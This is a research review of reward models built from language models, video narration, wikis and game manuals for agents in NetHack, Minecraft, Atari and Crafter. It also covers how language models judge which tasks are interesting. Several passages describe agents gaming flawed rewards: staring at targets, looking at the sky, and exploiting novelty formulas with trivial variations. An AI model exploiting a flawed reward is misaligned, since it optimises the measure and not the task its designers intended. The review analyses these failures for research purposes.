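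Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether the language model could discourage repetition without any counts. They showed it pairs of short sequences instead of single moments and told it to avoid repetitive ones. This worked about as well as the counts. But performance collapsed if the model judged only screens collected in advance, or if the reward depended only on the current observation, which doesn't show how often an event has already happened.

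The same paper contains the most direct evidence that such rewards reflect usefulness. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it, so it measures how much the state contributes to the task. In three test domains, the rewards derived from a language model's preferences correlated more strongly with value estimates from well-trained agents than with those from beginners, and more strongly than the environment's own reward did. In the word game Wordle, the correlation with a nearly optimal player's value estimates was almost perfect. Despite a high overall correlation, the rewards could still be wrong about a particular class of events, such as routine maintenance, but a reward that mainly tracked drama would be unlikely to correlate so well with value. However, the prompts in these tests asked about progress toward a goal.

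Researchers still use Motif as a point of comparison in 2026. For instance, in *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) found that their planning agent, which builds its own symbolic description of a task, transferred what it had learned to new tasks better than Motif did. In NetHack itself, researchers have shifted their attention toward language models that play the game directly. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains such agents on the game's own score but judges them mainly by a measure of progress derived from human games, to avoid treating a high score as proof of good play.

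In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues tried using a language model as the player and saw no progress, but *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes games in which Claude Opus 5.5 improved with experience. At its first checkpoint, the agent dug down to the eleventh dungeon level while still at the lowest experience level, prayed at the wrong moment and died with a score of 576. At the tenth checkpoint, it waited until it was in serious trouble before praying, recovered fully and reached 25,822. In the earlier game, it rushed deeper and neglected survival, much like the agent trained on the game's score in 2023. We can't tell from a single game why it rushed, but a language model that plays the game itself can act directly on a mistaken idea of what matters, without a reward model.

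## What do gameplay videos, wikis and manuals teach a reward model to notice?

NetHack reports events in sentences its designers wrote, but many games show mostly pictures, so researchers have to find the words elsewhere. One such game is Minecraft, a three-dimensional game of exploring, mining and building, which also has no built-in score to maximize. But more than 100 million people play it, and many discuss it on YouTube and forums or document it on a wiki. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out to turn this material into a source of knowledge for agents.

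### From narration to reward

They gathered more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos totaling 33 years, 6,735 wiki pages, and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. They dropped videos with fewer than 100 views and posts with a score below 5, so the selection partly reflects popularity. The wiki pages and Reddit posts remained available for later research. Only the videos went into the reward model, so the experiments below test what players say aloud over their own footage.

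The reward model, MineCLIP, is CLIP trained further on 640,000 short clips, each paired with the player's words. To find the clips, the researchers searched the transcripts for the names of the game's creatures, blocks and items. They picked a random moment in each matching passage and cut out the 8 to 16 seconds around it. The clips add up to 119 days at most, or about 1 percent of the footage. If a player digs for ten minutes while talking about a birthday party, that footage contributes no clips because the player never names anything in the game.

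MineCLIP learned to match clips with speech in the way that CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions. During play, it compares the agent's last 16 frames with the task, such as "shear a sheep", and with a list of alternatives, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The reward is

reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct task and N is the number of texts on the list. With four texts, a random guess would give each a probability of 0.25. If P is 0.7 the agent earns 0.45, and if P is 0.2 it earns nothing. The formula thus supplies a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves open. This mattered a great deal. Agents trained with it hunted a cow successfully in 83.5 percent of attempts, while agents that received P itself never succeeded. The reward also depends on the list, since it measures how much better the task fits the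 footage than the alternatives do.

The game could check the results of eight of the twelve tasks, and for these the agents also earned a reward for success. Across the eight, Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and rewards they designed by hand using hidden information about the game. Eight tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good, and the results for single tasks varied widely. For example, agents succeeded in 8.1 percent of sheep hunts with MineCLIP, compared with 41.9 percent with the hand-designed reward. With the original CLIP, which was not trained on the Minecraft videos, they never succeeded on these tasks.

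All eight tasks involved animals or monsters, which have names that players use. MineDojo also has survival tasks, in which the player gets hungry and has to find food, but the MineCLIP experiments did not include them, so the experiments provide no evidence about upkeep.

The researchers also tested how well MineCLIP could judge whether a task had been completed. They compared its judgments with people's, using a measure that penalizes both missed successes and false alarms. It scored at least 97 out of 100 on each of four simple tasks, such as digging a hole, but only 63.7 on "build a house". Sixteen frames may show too little of a long building job. The amount of footage is probably not the problem, because YouTube has many videos of Minecraft houses.

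### Agents that stared

Fan and colleagues noticed that agents rewarded with the raw probability might stare at an object without moving closer. For things that stay in one place, such as a portal to another world, they instead rewarded the change in P from one step to the next. Over an episode these changes add up to the last value of P minus the first, so an agent that keeps staring earns nothing more. The same method failed for animals, and no cow hunt succeeded. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also got poor results when they rewarded changes in a different reward. They suspect that small errors in the model's estimates swamp the real change over a single step.

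Other researchers also had difficulty with tasks involving animals. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023) attributes the failures of MineDojo's agent to a reward that did not rise consistently as the agent approached its target. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, whether it was near or far. One agent that had to hunt a chicken never caught one and tended to keep looking at the sky, which suggests that views of the sky earned a high reward.

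In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the agents stared instead of hunting, even though hunting would have brought more reward. A successful hunt gave a reward of 100, while the MineCLIP reward was multiplied by 0.1, so staring gave less than 0.1 per step. With their discount of γ = 0.99, even endless staring is worth less than 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, whereas a kill 200 steps away is worth about 13.5. An agent that knew how to catch a chicken would therefore have done so. The MineCLIP reward failed because it did not signal when the agent was getting closer, so it did not lead the agent to a first success it could learn from.

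Reporting bias might explain why the reward ignored distance. Players may say "there's a cow" when one comes into view without describing the walk toward it. Nobody has measured this, and the training method offers a simpler explanation. To match a clip with its own text rather than with texts about other things, the model only needs to detect that a cow is present. The cow's distance makes little difference to this matching, so training does little to teach it, even if players describe every step.

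### Using size to measure progress

Jiang and colleagues made two changes to produce a model called CLIP4MC. They first cleaned the data by transcribing the audio again with better software, dividing each clip into three parts and keeping the part that best matched the words. From 1.28 million of these clips, they kept the best half, giving priority to those in which the named object took up a large part of the picture.

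The second change was to the training. An animal looks bigger as the agent approaches, so the researchers used its apparent size as a stand-in for progress. Whenever the named object filled less than 2 percent of the picture, they sometimes replaced the clip with an unrelated one. The probability of a replacement was

P(swap) = 0.5 × (1 − size / 0.02)

where size is the fraction of the picture that the object fills. An object that fills 1 percent gives a probability of 0.25, and one that is barely visible gives nearly 0.5. The model thus learned to be less confident about distant targets, and its reward rose more reliably as the agent got closer. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over four training runs.

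| Task | Released MineCLIP | Cleaner data | Cleaner data and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |

Hunting improved most, presumably because a wounded animal runs away and the agent has to chase it, whereas a cow lets itself be milked and spiders and zombies come to the agent. The separate effect of the cleaner data is uncertain because the standard errors for hunting with it were between 10 and 18 percentage points. But the agent trained on cleaner data began to behave sensibly in the chicken hunt, which supports the researchers' view that mismatched speech and pictures had caused the sky-gazing.

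These percentages are comparable only within a study. Agents trained with the released MineCLIP succeeded at hunting cows 11.6 percent of the time in this study and 83.5 percent in the original experiments, where they also learned by imitating their own best episodes. Fan and colleagues had also trained their agents to move smoothly, because jerky movement produced footage unlike human play and made the reward less reliable. MineCLIP's reward therefore depends partly on how closely the agent's view resembles an ordinary YouTube video.

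When Jiang and colleagues cleaned their data without favoring large objects, the model became slightly better at finding the right clip for a text (14.1 percent of the time, against 13.1). But the agents trained with it were worse at hunting cows, succeeding 12.1 percent of the time, against 17.3. The researchers concluded that matching video to text is not quite the same goal as producing a useful reward, though both differences are small and the second is well within the noise.

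Jiang and Lu went further and dropped MineCLIP's overall score. They used the model only to estimate which parts of the picture showed the target, then rewarded the agent for the area these parts covered, with extra weight near the center. Agents trained this way succeeded in 71.3 percent of cow hunts, compared with 3.8 percent for the ordinary MineCLIP reward in the same study. When two cows were present, removing the extra weight reduced success from 67.0 to 14.5 percent, apparently because agents tried to keep both cows in view and approached neither.

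Apparent size measures distance, which is only one part of most tasks. The reward doesn't depend on the verb, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same reward until the environment confirms a success. Jiang and colleagues considered size ineffective for "dig a hole", because there is no hole to see until the agent has dug one. But when Jiang and Lu rewarded an agent for how much of the picture seemed to show a hole, it did learn to dig. Resting is a harder case, because there is nothing to approach. Rewarding size also encourages the agent to approach everything. Jiang and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent has to get close to a thing before it can learn about it, even if it should later keep away.

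### Wrong words and missing words

In the chicken hunt, the problem was misalignment, meaning that the words in the training data were about a different moment or topic than the picture. Omission is a separate problem, in which nobody describes the event. Better filtering can reduce misalignment, because the 33 years of footage include clips in which someone says "chicken" while a chicken is visible, but it can't supply words that nobody spoke. A filter that selects for large, clearly visible objects may even make omission worse by discarding footage of everything else.

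The closest evidence on what players talk about comes from research on Let's Plays, videos in which people comment on their own play for an audience. Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018), in *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, watched hours of these videos and ranked the kinds of comment roughly by frequency. Reactions to what was on the screen came first, such as explaining or joking about a death. Stories about things outside the game came second; players have to talk almost constantly to keep their audience, even when nothing is happening in the game. Shah, Guzdial and Riedl (2019), in *Automated Let's Play Commentary*, describe the same mixture of explaining and entertaining in Minecraft videos. Neither paper includes a count of how often players mention routine actions, so the ranking is only suggestive.

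Omission may cause misalignment between transcript and video, because players talk about other things during dull stretches. Suppose a player tells a story about yesterday's zombie attack while digging a tunnel. A search for "zombie" would pair the story with a picture of the tunnel. A good filter would discard the pair, but the digging would still have no description.

Players may also say nothing during difficult moments. *Label-Free Subjective Player Experience Modelling via Let's Play Videos* (2024) tries to estimate players' emotions from how loudly they speak. It treats both very loud and very quiet moments as signs of strong feeling, assuming that players raise their voices at events and fall silent to concentrate. If players do fall silent to concentrate, transcripts will lack commentary on some of the most demanding play.

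Uploaders may also cut repetitive play from Minecraft videos, but nobody seems to have compared the videos with the full sessions. Evidence from the MineDojo collection is mixed. Annotators who looked for task ideas in tutorial videos found projects such as an automated mining machine and a cactus that reaches the sky, not everyday chores, but they may have skipped chores because they were choosing what would make a good task. Some of the videos run for many hours, which suggests that their makers cut little.

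Footage can preserve routine actions even when nobody mentions them. Jiang and Lu tested STEVE-1, an agent built on a model trained to imitate players' actions in online videos without using their words. It collected dirt in 75 percent of attempts and killed spiders in 73 percent, but succeeded in at most 14 percent of its other hunts. Jiang and Lu attribute this to strong habits of digging and of killing certain animals. Digging is among the most routine actions in Minecraft, so missing descriptions may be a bigger problem than missing footage. To test this, researchers could train two reward models on the same videos, one with the players' own words and one with descriptions of every few seconds of play.

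### Rules from the manual

Manual writers have a reason to state what a player on YouTube takes for granted, because their readers have not played the game yet. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used a method called Read and Reward to turn the manuals of four Atari games into rewards.

One language model searched the manual for answers to general questions, such as what the objective is and how to score, and for what happens when the player hits each of the ten objects that stood out most in the text. A second, larger model received these answers and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player should hit a ghost to win. During play, a simple program checked whether the player's character was touching an object. The reward for each contact was +5 if the model had answered yes and −5 if it had answered no.

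The second model was necessary because readers have to infer some of what a manual implies. The manual for *Skiing* states that the aim is to finish in the shortest time and, elsewhere, that a player who hits a tree loses time. It never states that hitting a tree worsens the final result. A person infers this without noticing, but a program that looked only for explicit statements about reward would miss it.

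Wu and colleagues made three of the games harder by withholding the score until the end of each game. With one learning algorithm, the manual raised the average score over three training runs from −23.0 to −2.2 in *Tennis*, from 1,999 to 3,001 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and from 2.1 to 10 in *Breakout*. When agents received the score during play as usual, the manual sped up learning but did not improve the final score. The manual therefore helped by supplying earlier feedback in games where the real reward came late.

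The method gives every contact a reward of the same size, so a dramatic collision can't count for more than a dull one, but a disaster also counts the same as a small setback. The method also judges each kind of object only once, so it misses changes during play. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, ghosts are deadly until the player eats an energy pill, and then they are worth extra points for a short time, but the reward for touching one never changes. The manual covers the pills, so the information is lost when the method converts the text into a reward.

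The method also considers only contact, so it ignores behavior such as waiting for a ghost to pass. Wu and colleagues expect that this simplification could fail in a three-dimensional game like Minecraft. Even in two dimensions, recognizing the objects was difficult. In *Skiing*, their system sometimes merged the skier with a tree or missed a flag, so the agent did not receive the intended reward. For the other three games, they read object positions directly from the game's memory.

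### What each source leaves out

Sources about games differ in what they include, just as newspapers and encyclopedias do. The middle columns of this table are inferences from the examples above and below, because no experiment has trained agents on the same game with all four sources.

| Source | Usually includes | Usually leaves out | Use as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrated video | What things look like, reactions, stories | Rules that players already know, reasons for routine actions | MineCLIP and CLIP4MC |
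| Wiki | Recipes, creatures and mechanics | How often things happen, what matters at the moment | Short Wikipedia summaries of Atari games |
| Walkthrough | The order of the main steps | Preparation, waiting, failed attempts | Proposed for MineDojo |
| Manual | The objective, scoring and penalties | What success looks like, how long things take | Read and Reward |

A video can show how a cow moves when it flees, which is hard to describe well in a manual, even over several paragraphs. But someone who watches a skilled player may never learn that the player is avoiding trees to save time, because a skilled player rarely hits one. In that case, a manual is the better source for learning what to avoid, though a video is still better for showing how to avoid it.

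A short text can work as well as a long one. Wu and colleagues tried the "Gameplay" sections of Wikipedia, which had fewer than four lines per game, compared with about two pages in the manuals. For *Pac-Man*, the first model gave the same answer to three questions, that the player earns points by eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. The agents scored just as well with Wikipedia as with the manual. The method uses only a yes or no for each object, so a short summary was enough. A reward for upkeep would probably need more detail, since a summary of a survival game is unlikely to explain when to eat.

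The Minecraft wiki that Fan and colleagues collected covers almost every part of the game's mechanics, including the recipes for all craftable objects. A reference work has to describe dirt as well as dragons, so it should be less likely to omit ordinary things. But it describes each thing about once, no matter how common the thing is in play. A reward model would still have to learn from another source that the player needs food many times and a particular trophy only once.

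In MineDojo, Fan and colleagues asked GPT-3 how to make a gold pickaxe, and it wrote a nine-step walkthrough that goes from cutting trees to mining stone, iron and gold. The list skips from mining iron to gathering iron ingots, but in the game the player has to build a furnace and smelt the ore first, and also needs better pickaxes along the way. The researchers suggested that MineCLIP could reward such steps one after another, but did not try it. If they had used this list, the agent would have received no reward for building the furnace, which it needed to make the pickaxe.

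Newer methods rely less on what players happen to say. *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning usually requires researchers to extract a score from each game, and describes work that instead infers players' actions from unlabeled video and imitates them. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), a vision-language model adds rewards to recorded gameplay, and an agent learns from the recordings. In a toy problem, the agent also learned to estimate these rewards. A vision-language model can label stretches where the player is silent or talking about something else, but its judgments of what deserves a reward may come from captions that people wrote. In robotics, *TeViR* (2025) and *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use a model to generate a video of the task and reward the robot for matching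 it.

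## What do language models count as interesting when they choose an agent's tasks?

OMNI, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model only to help choose which tasks the agent practices. If those choices are skewed, the agent may neglect a dull skill even if that skill would bring a high reward.

### Why learnable tasks never run out

Open-ended learning is research on agents that keep acquiring new skills without a final goal. One way for such an agent to choose its next task is by learning progress, which measures how fast its success rate on a task is changing. The success rate stays flat on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks it cannot learn, so the agent practices those in between.

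Limiting an agent to tasks it can learn still leaves too many tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that forever learns to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations. Earlier researchers tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty, but agents exploited the formulas by producing many trivial variations.

OMNI uses a language model to pick interesting tasks, on the premise that people write about what interests or bores them. This approach treats reporting bias as useful. A complete log of human activity would consist mostly of breathing and blinking, so it would be little help in identifying which skills people think are worth learning.

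The method first measures the agent's success rate on each task and corrects it for what random actions would achieve. It then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate, one of which responds more slowly to change. Learning progress is the gap between them:

LP = |f(fast average) − f(slow average)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. Learning progress is 0.19 when the slow average is 10 percent and the fast one is 20 percent, but only 0.015 when they are 80 and 90 percent. The vertical bars mean that falling success also counts, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. Tasks with more learning progress get larger sampling weights, so the agent practices them more often.

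The interestingness model then reduces some of these weights. The program labels the agent's most successful task as interesting and prompts the language model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do that task. It repeats this with the most successful unlabeled task until every task has a label. Finally, it multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001.

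A task counts as interesting unless the language model rejects it, so the model never has to pick the most exciting one. In the example prompts for Crafter, the only rejected tasks repeat something the agent can already do. This mainly tests whether the model recognizes repetition, not whether it prefers striking events.

### What the agents learned in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI on 1,128 tasks in a modified version of Crafter. They considered 15 interesting, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. Another 90 were repeats that they considered boring, such as "collect 7 wood". The remaining 1,023 represented tasks far beyond the agent's ability, and the researchers fixed its success rate on them at zero.

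If these 105 interesting and boring tasks all had equal learning progress, the boring ones would take up 86 percent of the practice on them without the language model and 0.6 percent with it. The table shows the median results of ten training runs per method. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at it at least 20 percent of the time.

| How the method chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on these | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on these |
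|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 0.52 | 55 | 0.42 |
| Learning progress and interestingness model | 14 | 0.78 | 82 | 0.56 |

The agents trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although they rarely practiced them. They probably learned these repetitive tasks while pursuing other goals, because crafting requires collecting materials repeatedly. An agent can therefore learn a routine task that the model labels boring if a task labeled interesting depends on it.

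OMNI also did better in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Its agents learned 8 of 1,364 tasks, compared with 4 for learning progress alone.

### Who decided what was boring?

Zhang and colleagues checked the language model's judgment against what they called an oracle, a set of weights they chose by hand. In Crafter, they gave their 15 interesting tasks a weight of 1 and all others 0.001. Agents trained with GPT-3's judgments did about as well as those trained with the oracle, and the researchers concluded that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting.

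However, this comparison only shows agreement with the researchers' own labels. GPT-3's prompt also included three worked examples of this labeling. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting.

The labels also depended on changes to the game. The researchers removed its survival component, so the agent no longer had to find food or fight enemies. They also dropped sleeping and planting from the tasks. They explained that survival would add noise, since an agent might fail to make a pickaxe only because it had bad luck with food or a monster.

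"Collect drink" stayed on the list of interesting tasks, while "collect 2 drink" counted as boring. In the original game, the player has to keep drinking to stay alive. Even in the modified game, crafting requires repeated collecting, so repeating a task can be necessary even when it is uninteresting as a new skill.

The researchers deliberately included repetitive tasks as distractors to test whether a language model could keep the agent from wasting practice on minor variations. Numerical repeats are an easy way to produce many of these. An agent that can collect six pieces of wood gains little from a separate lesson on collecting seven. But the label would become a problem if a designer used it to decide how much reward an agent should get for collecting wood during a task.

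The researchers also tested two other kinds of boring task. One kind was compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". In these shorter runs, OMNI's agents learned 11 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. Average success on the 15 interesting tasks was 0.59 for OMNI, 0.40 for learning progress alone and 0.62 for the oracle.

Compound tasks also provided the best evidence that the language model, GPT-3, did more than compare wording. The researchers replaced it with a program that turned task descriptions into vectors, grouped similar ones, and treated tasks in the same group as boring. When the only boring tasks were repeats, this program worked as well as GPT-3, so the main experiment did not require knowledge of what people find interesting. With compound tasks added, GPT-3 did significantly better.

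The other kind was synonyms, such as "gather wood" for an agent that could already "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled these boring, which is reasonable for a reader of English, but the agent had no prior knowledge of English and had to learn each wording separately. OMNI's agents learned 307 of the 630 interesting and boring tasks, barely more than the 302 learned using learning progress alone. When the researchers explained in the prompt that the agent didn't already know English, the number rose to 393, about the same as with the oracle.

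OMNI also performed best in the unmodified game, but each method had only three runs. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three of the second by chance one time in 20. The researchers measured success on assigned tasks, so this result does not show how the model values survival acts.

### Interesting to a human or useful to the learner?

The synonym experiment illustrates a more general objection that Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They accept that OMNI works in practice, but argue that it in effect selects tasks a human would want to learn next. An artificial learner has different knowledge and learns differently, so it may need different tasks. A language model also has no special ability to predict what it could itself learn next.

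One proposal defines interestingness as expected progress in compression, meaning how much more briefly a system will be able to describe its data after further work. In the proposal's theoretical analysis, expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and test results from three simple computing systems matched this. The measure doesn't depend on what people write about, so it doesn't introduce reporting bias. But a system could make endless progress on things of no use to anyone, which is the problem OMNI was meant to solve.

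In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent estimates its own learning progress and uses the estimate to prioritize goals. Such estimates can correct mistaken assumptions about which tasks are hard for an agent, but they do not determine which skills are worth having.

### When the model also invents the tasks

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 invent tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen. Its suggestions included slicing a potato and finding the coffee machine. The agents learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and used learning progress. But the random tasks could require up to ten successive kitchen states, such as a broken egg followed by a potato in the sink and sliced bread. Much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from proposing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones.

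*OMNI-EPIC* also has a model write the code for the simulated world and the reward. The system keeps an archive of tasks the agent has learned or failed, and includes a few similar ones in the prompt for the next task. A second model check compares the proposal with its closest matches in the archive and can reject it. The system then trains a small wheeled robot on the task and, if training fails, prompts the model for a modified version.

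In the one training run the researchers illustrate in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, while the second check rejected only 1. The first model may have proposed good tasks, or the two checks may have favored the same kinds of tasks and so rarely gave different results.

The published examples include robot soccer, a search-and-rescue mission and bridges with moving segments. Another is a cleaning job in which the robot sorts bricks, metal and wood into bins while avoiding a moving bulldozer and excavator. These hazards are only weak evidence of a salience skew. We might expect them from a model that rates plain cleaning as uninteresting, but the researchers selected the examples to show variety, and the prompt asked for interesting tasks.

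To test the interestingness model, the researchers removed both the request for interesting tasks and the second check. The resulting tasks covered a significantly smaller range, as measured by the similarity of their descriptions and code. This is evidence that the model increased variety, and it does not rely on the model's own assessment of the tasks.

Their measure of progress is less independent because it counts a task only if the agent learns it and a language model also rates it as interesting compared with earlier tasks. This favors systems that use a language model to choose interesting tasks. The researchers also ran a study in which 50 people agreed with the system 72.7 percent of the time about whether the robot had completed its tasks, but they were not asked whether the tasks were interesting.

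Optimization could make these problems worse. Zhang and colleagues expect that training a task generator to score well on an interestingness model would eventually expose flaws in that model, and they suggest updating it with human feedback.

### Do people find the same things interesting?

More recent studies have compared models with people directly, mostly in mathematics and games. In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people and 12 language models rated competition-style math problems from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings explained between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the human group explained 72 percent of the variation in ratings from the other half, so the best models did about as well as could be expected.

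The models were worse at reproducing the range of people's opinions. Turning one half of the human ratings into the other would require moving each rating by an average of 9.5 points. Turning GPT-5's ratings into the human ratings would require an average move of 21.2 points, and only one small model came close to 9.5. An agent that relies on one model may therefore get a narrower idea of what is interesting than it would from a group of people.

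The models' interest ratings also tracked difficulty closely. Difficulty explained at least 90 percent of the variation in the reasoning models' ratings, compared with an average of 47 percent for individual people. Some of this gap may be noise, since each person rated only ten problems. If the pattern carries over to agents, though, a model might undervalue easy tasks that still need doing.

Agreement was much weaker for problems that language models had written. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. This matters for systems like *OMNI-EPIC*, in which a model judges tasks that a model wrote.

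In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people rated the fun of 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people judged the games without playing them. Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings poorly. Reasoning generally helped, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. In the written reasoning the researchers could inspect, at least 95 percent of responses mentioned challenge, and nearly all mentioned strategic richness. The comparison did not include people's reasons, so it doesn't show whether the models paid too much attention to challenge.

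*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared a language model's judgments with choices people had made for their own purposes. Contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, list the main results at the start of each file. Given one theorem from such a list and one unlisted theorem in the same field, Qwen2.5-32B rated the listed one higher 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A formula based on features such as the length of the proof relative to the statement reached 78 percent, and the two combined reached 81 percent.

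The model had an advantage on curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. This helps it predict such lists, but an agent may need a less celebrated result.

People's choices were only weakly related to use. Ranking theorems by how much later proofs relied on them identified the listed theorem 58 percent of the time. A model that perfectly imitated what mathematicians single out would therefore still miss many of the results that later proofs rely on most. This resembles the gap between salience and usefulness, although a file's main results are often its end products, which we would expect other proofs to use less than the steps leading up to them.

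The model did poorly on definitions, identifying those that contributors had listed as important 55 percent of the time. Judging definitions by their later use was more accurate, at 68 percent. Gangloff concludes that people value definitions for what they make possible, which is hard to recognize in advance. An agent's preparatory work may be hard to judge for the same reason, but the study did not test agents.

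Close variations were also difficult to rank. When a language model wrote alternative versions of a theorem, such as special cases and weaker forms, the judge ranked the original first in 45 percent of groups, while random guessing would do so in 26 percent. Models may be able to detect that two tasks are similar but not identify which one is worth keeping. Both judges were released in 2024, so current models may do better.

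### Familiar projects rather than dramatic ones

Models that choose their own tasks often choose conventional ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks over many runs. The agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and several programs to check for special numbers. All are familiar programming exercises, and none is dramatic.

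Nachkov and colleagues describe the tasks their agent chose as common in the training data, though they did not count how often those tasks appear there. The agent also repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had done them, so gaps in its memory caused some of the narrowness in its choices. It chose more novel tasks when a user asked for them, but the effect faded because it did not save the request.

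In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents without an assigned task settled into working on projects, studying their own behavior or philosophizing. The paper suggests that these patterns reflect the models' training data and design. Training the models to be helpful assistants could also explain some of the patterns, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

A comparison with human writing gives firmer evidence of narrowness. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), the most common kind of math problem asked students to compute something. It made up about 49 percent of the problems written by people and 81 percent of those written by models. Less than 1 percent of the models' problems asked students to analyze worked reasoning, and less than 1 percent asked them to connect representations.

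Similar answers are not by themselves a sign of a narrow model, so a model's answers need to be compared with people's answers to the same prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticizes an earlier claim that language models are converging on the same outputs, partly because the researchers who made it had not measured how similar people's answers would be.

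## Do language-model rewards undervalue upkeep, waiting and doing nothing?

On a long task, the best thing an agent can do is often upkeep (such as eating before it gets hungry), waiting (such as for a sapling to grow), or leaving finished work alone because any change would make it worse. In each case, much of the benefit comes from preventing something bad, and there is no caption for an event that didn't happen. NetHack shows a message when the player is starving but none when the player is comfortably fed, so a judge that relies on messages has little to reward.

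Long tasks depend on upkeep, waiting and doing nothing because small risks add up. Suppose a careless player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at each step and a careful player has a 1 in 10,000 chance. After 100 steps, their survival rates look similar, at about 90 and 99 percent. Over the 10,000 steps of a full Crafter episode, the careful player survives 37 percent of the time and the careless one about once in 22,000 episodes.

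An agent may still learn upkeep that isn't directly rewarded, because it can't earn any more reward once the player dies. But discounting weakens this incentive when the consequences of neglect are hundreds of steps away.

A designer can also make prevention worthwhile by penalizing the bad event, which, unlike its prevention, has a caption. The messages that Motif's reward model rated lowest include "You hit it. You are beginning to feel hungry." and "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." The first may have ranked low for another reason, since several other messages about an unseen "it" also did. The second ranked low despite describing a pleasant meal, which suggests that weakness from hunger lowered its rating. But Klissarov and colleagues set all rewards below the median to zero, so the agent received no direct penalty for going hungry.

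### What the hundredth meal earns

Even a judge that rates meals highly can't keep paying for them if the designer discounts repetition. Motif divides the reward for a message by the cube of its count. Klissarov and colleagues define the count as the number of previous appearances, which would mean dividing by zero the first time, so this calculation assumes that it includes the current appearance. The k-th identical meal message then pays r/k³, where r is the undiscounted reward. Any number of meals together earn at most about 1.2r, and the hundredth alone earns a millionth of r. If the designer replaces the cube with another exponent β, the k-th meal pays r/k^β:

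| Exponent β | Hundredth meal | First 100 meals together | Most that any number of meals can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000001r | 1.20r | 1.20r |
| 2 | 0.0001r | 1.63r | 1.64r |
| 1 | 0.01r | 5.19r | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.1r | 18.6r | No limit |
| 0 | r | 100r | No limit |

The total reward has a limit only when the exponent is greater than 1. With an exponent of exactly 1, it keeps growing, but so slowly that the total after 1,000 meals is only about 7.5r. A smaller exponent gives more reward for upkeep but also for pointless loops, and Motif's agent fell into such loops when the exponent was 0. Klissarov and colleagues found that the game score held up across a wide range of other values, so a designer may have some room to lower the exponent.

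The calculation overstates the problem for NetHack in one respect. The game names the food in its messages, so offers to eat a sewer rat and a rothe have separate counts, and a varied diet earns more reward than a monotonous one.

The indirect incentive can also be far larger than the direct reward. Suppose an agent finds a new message with reward r every 20 steps while it is alive, and skipping its hundredth meal would kill it 300 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the rewards it would lose have a discounted value of about 0.25r at the time of the meal, roughly 250,000 times the direct reward for the meal. This may partly explain why Motif's agent lived longer than one trained on the game score.

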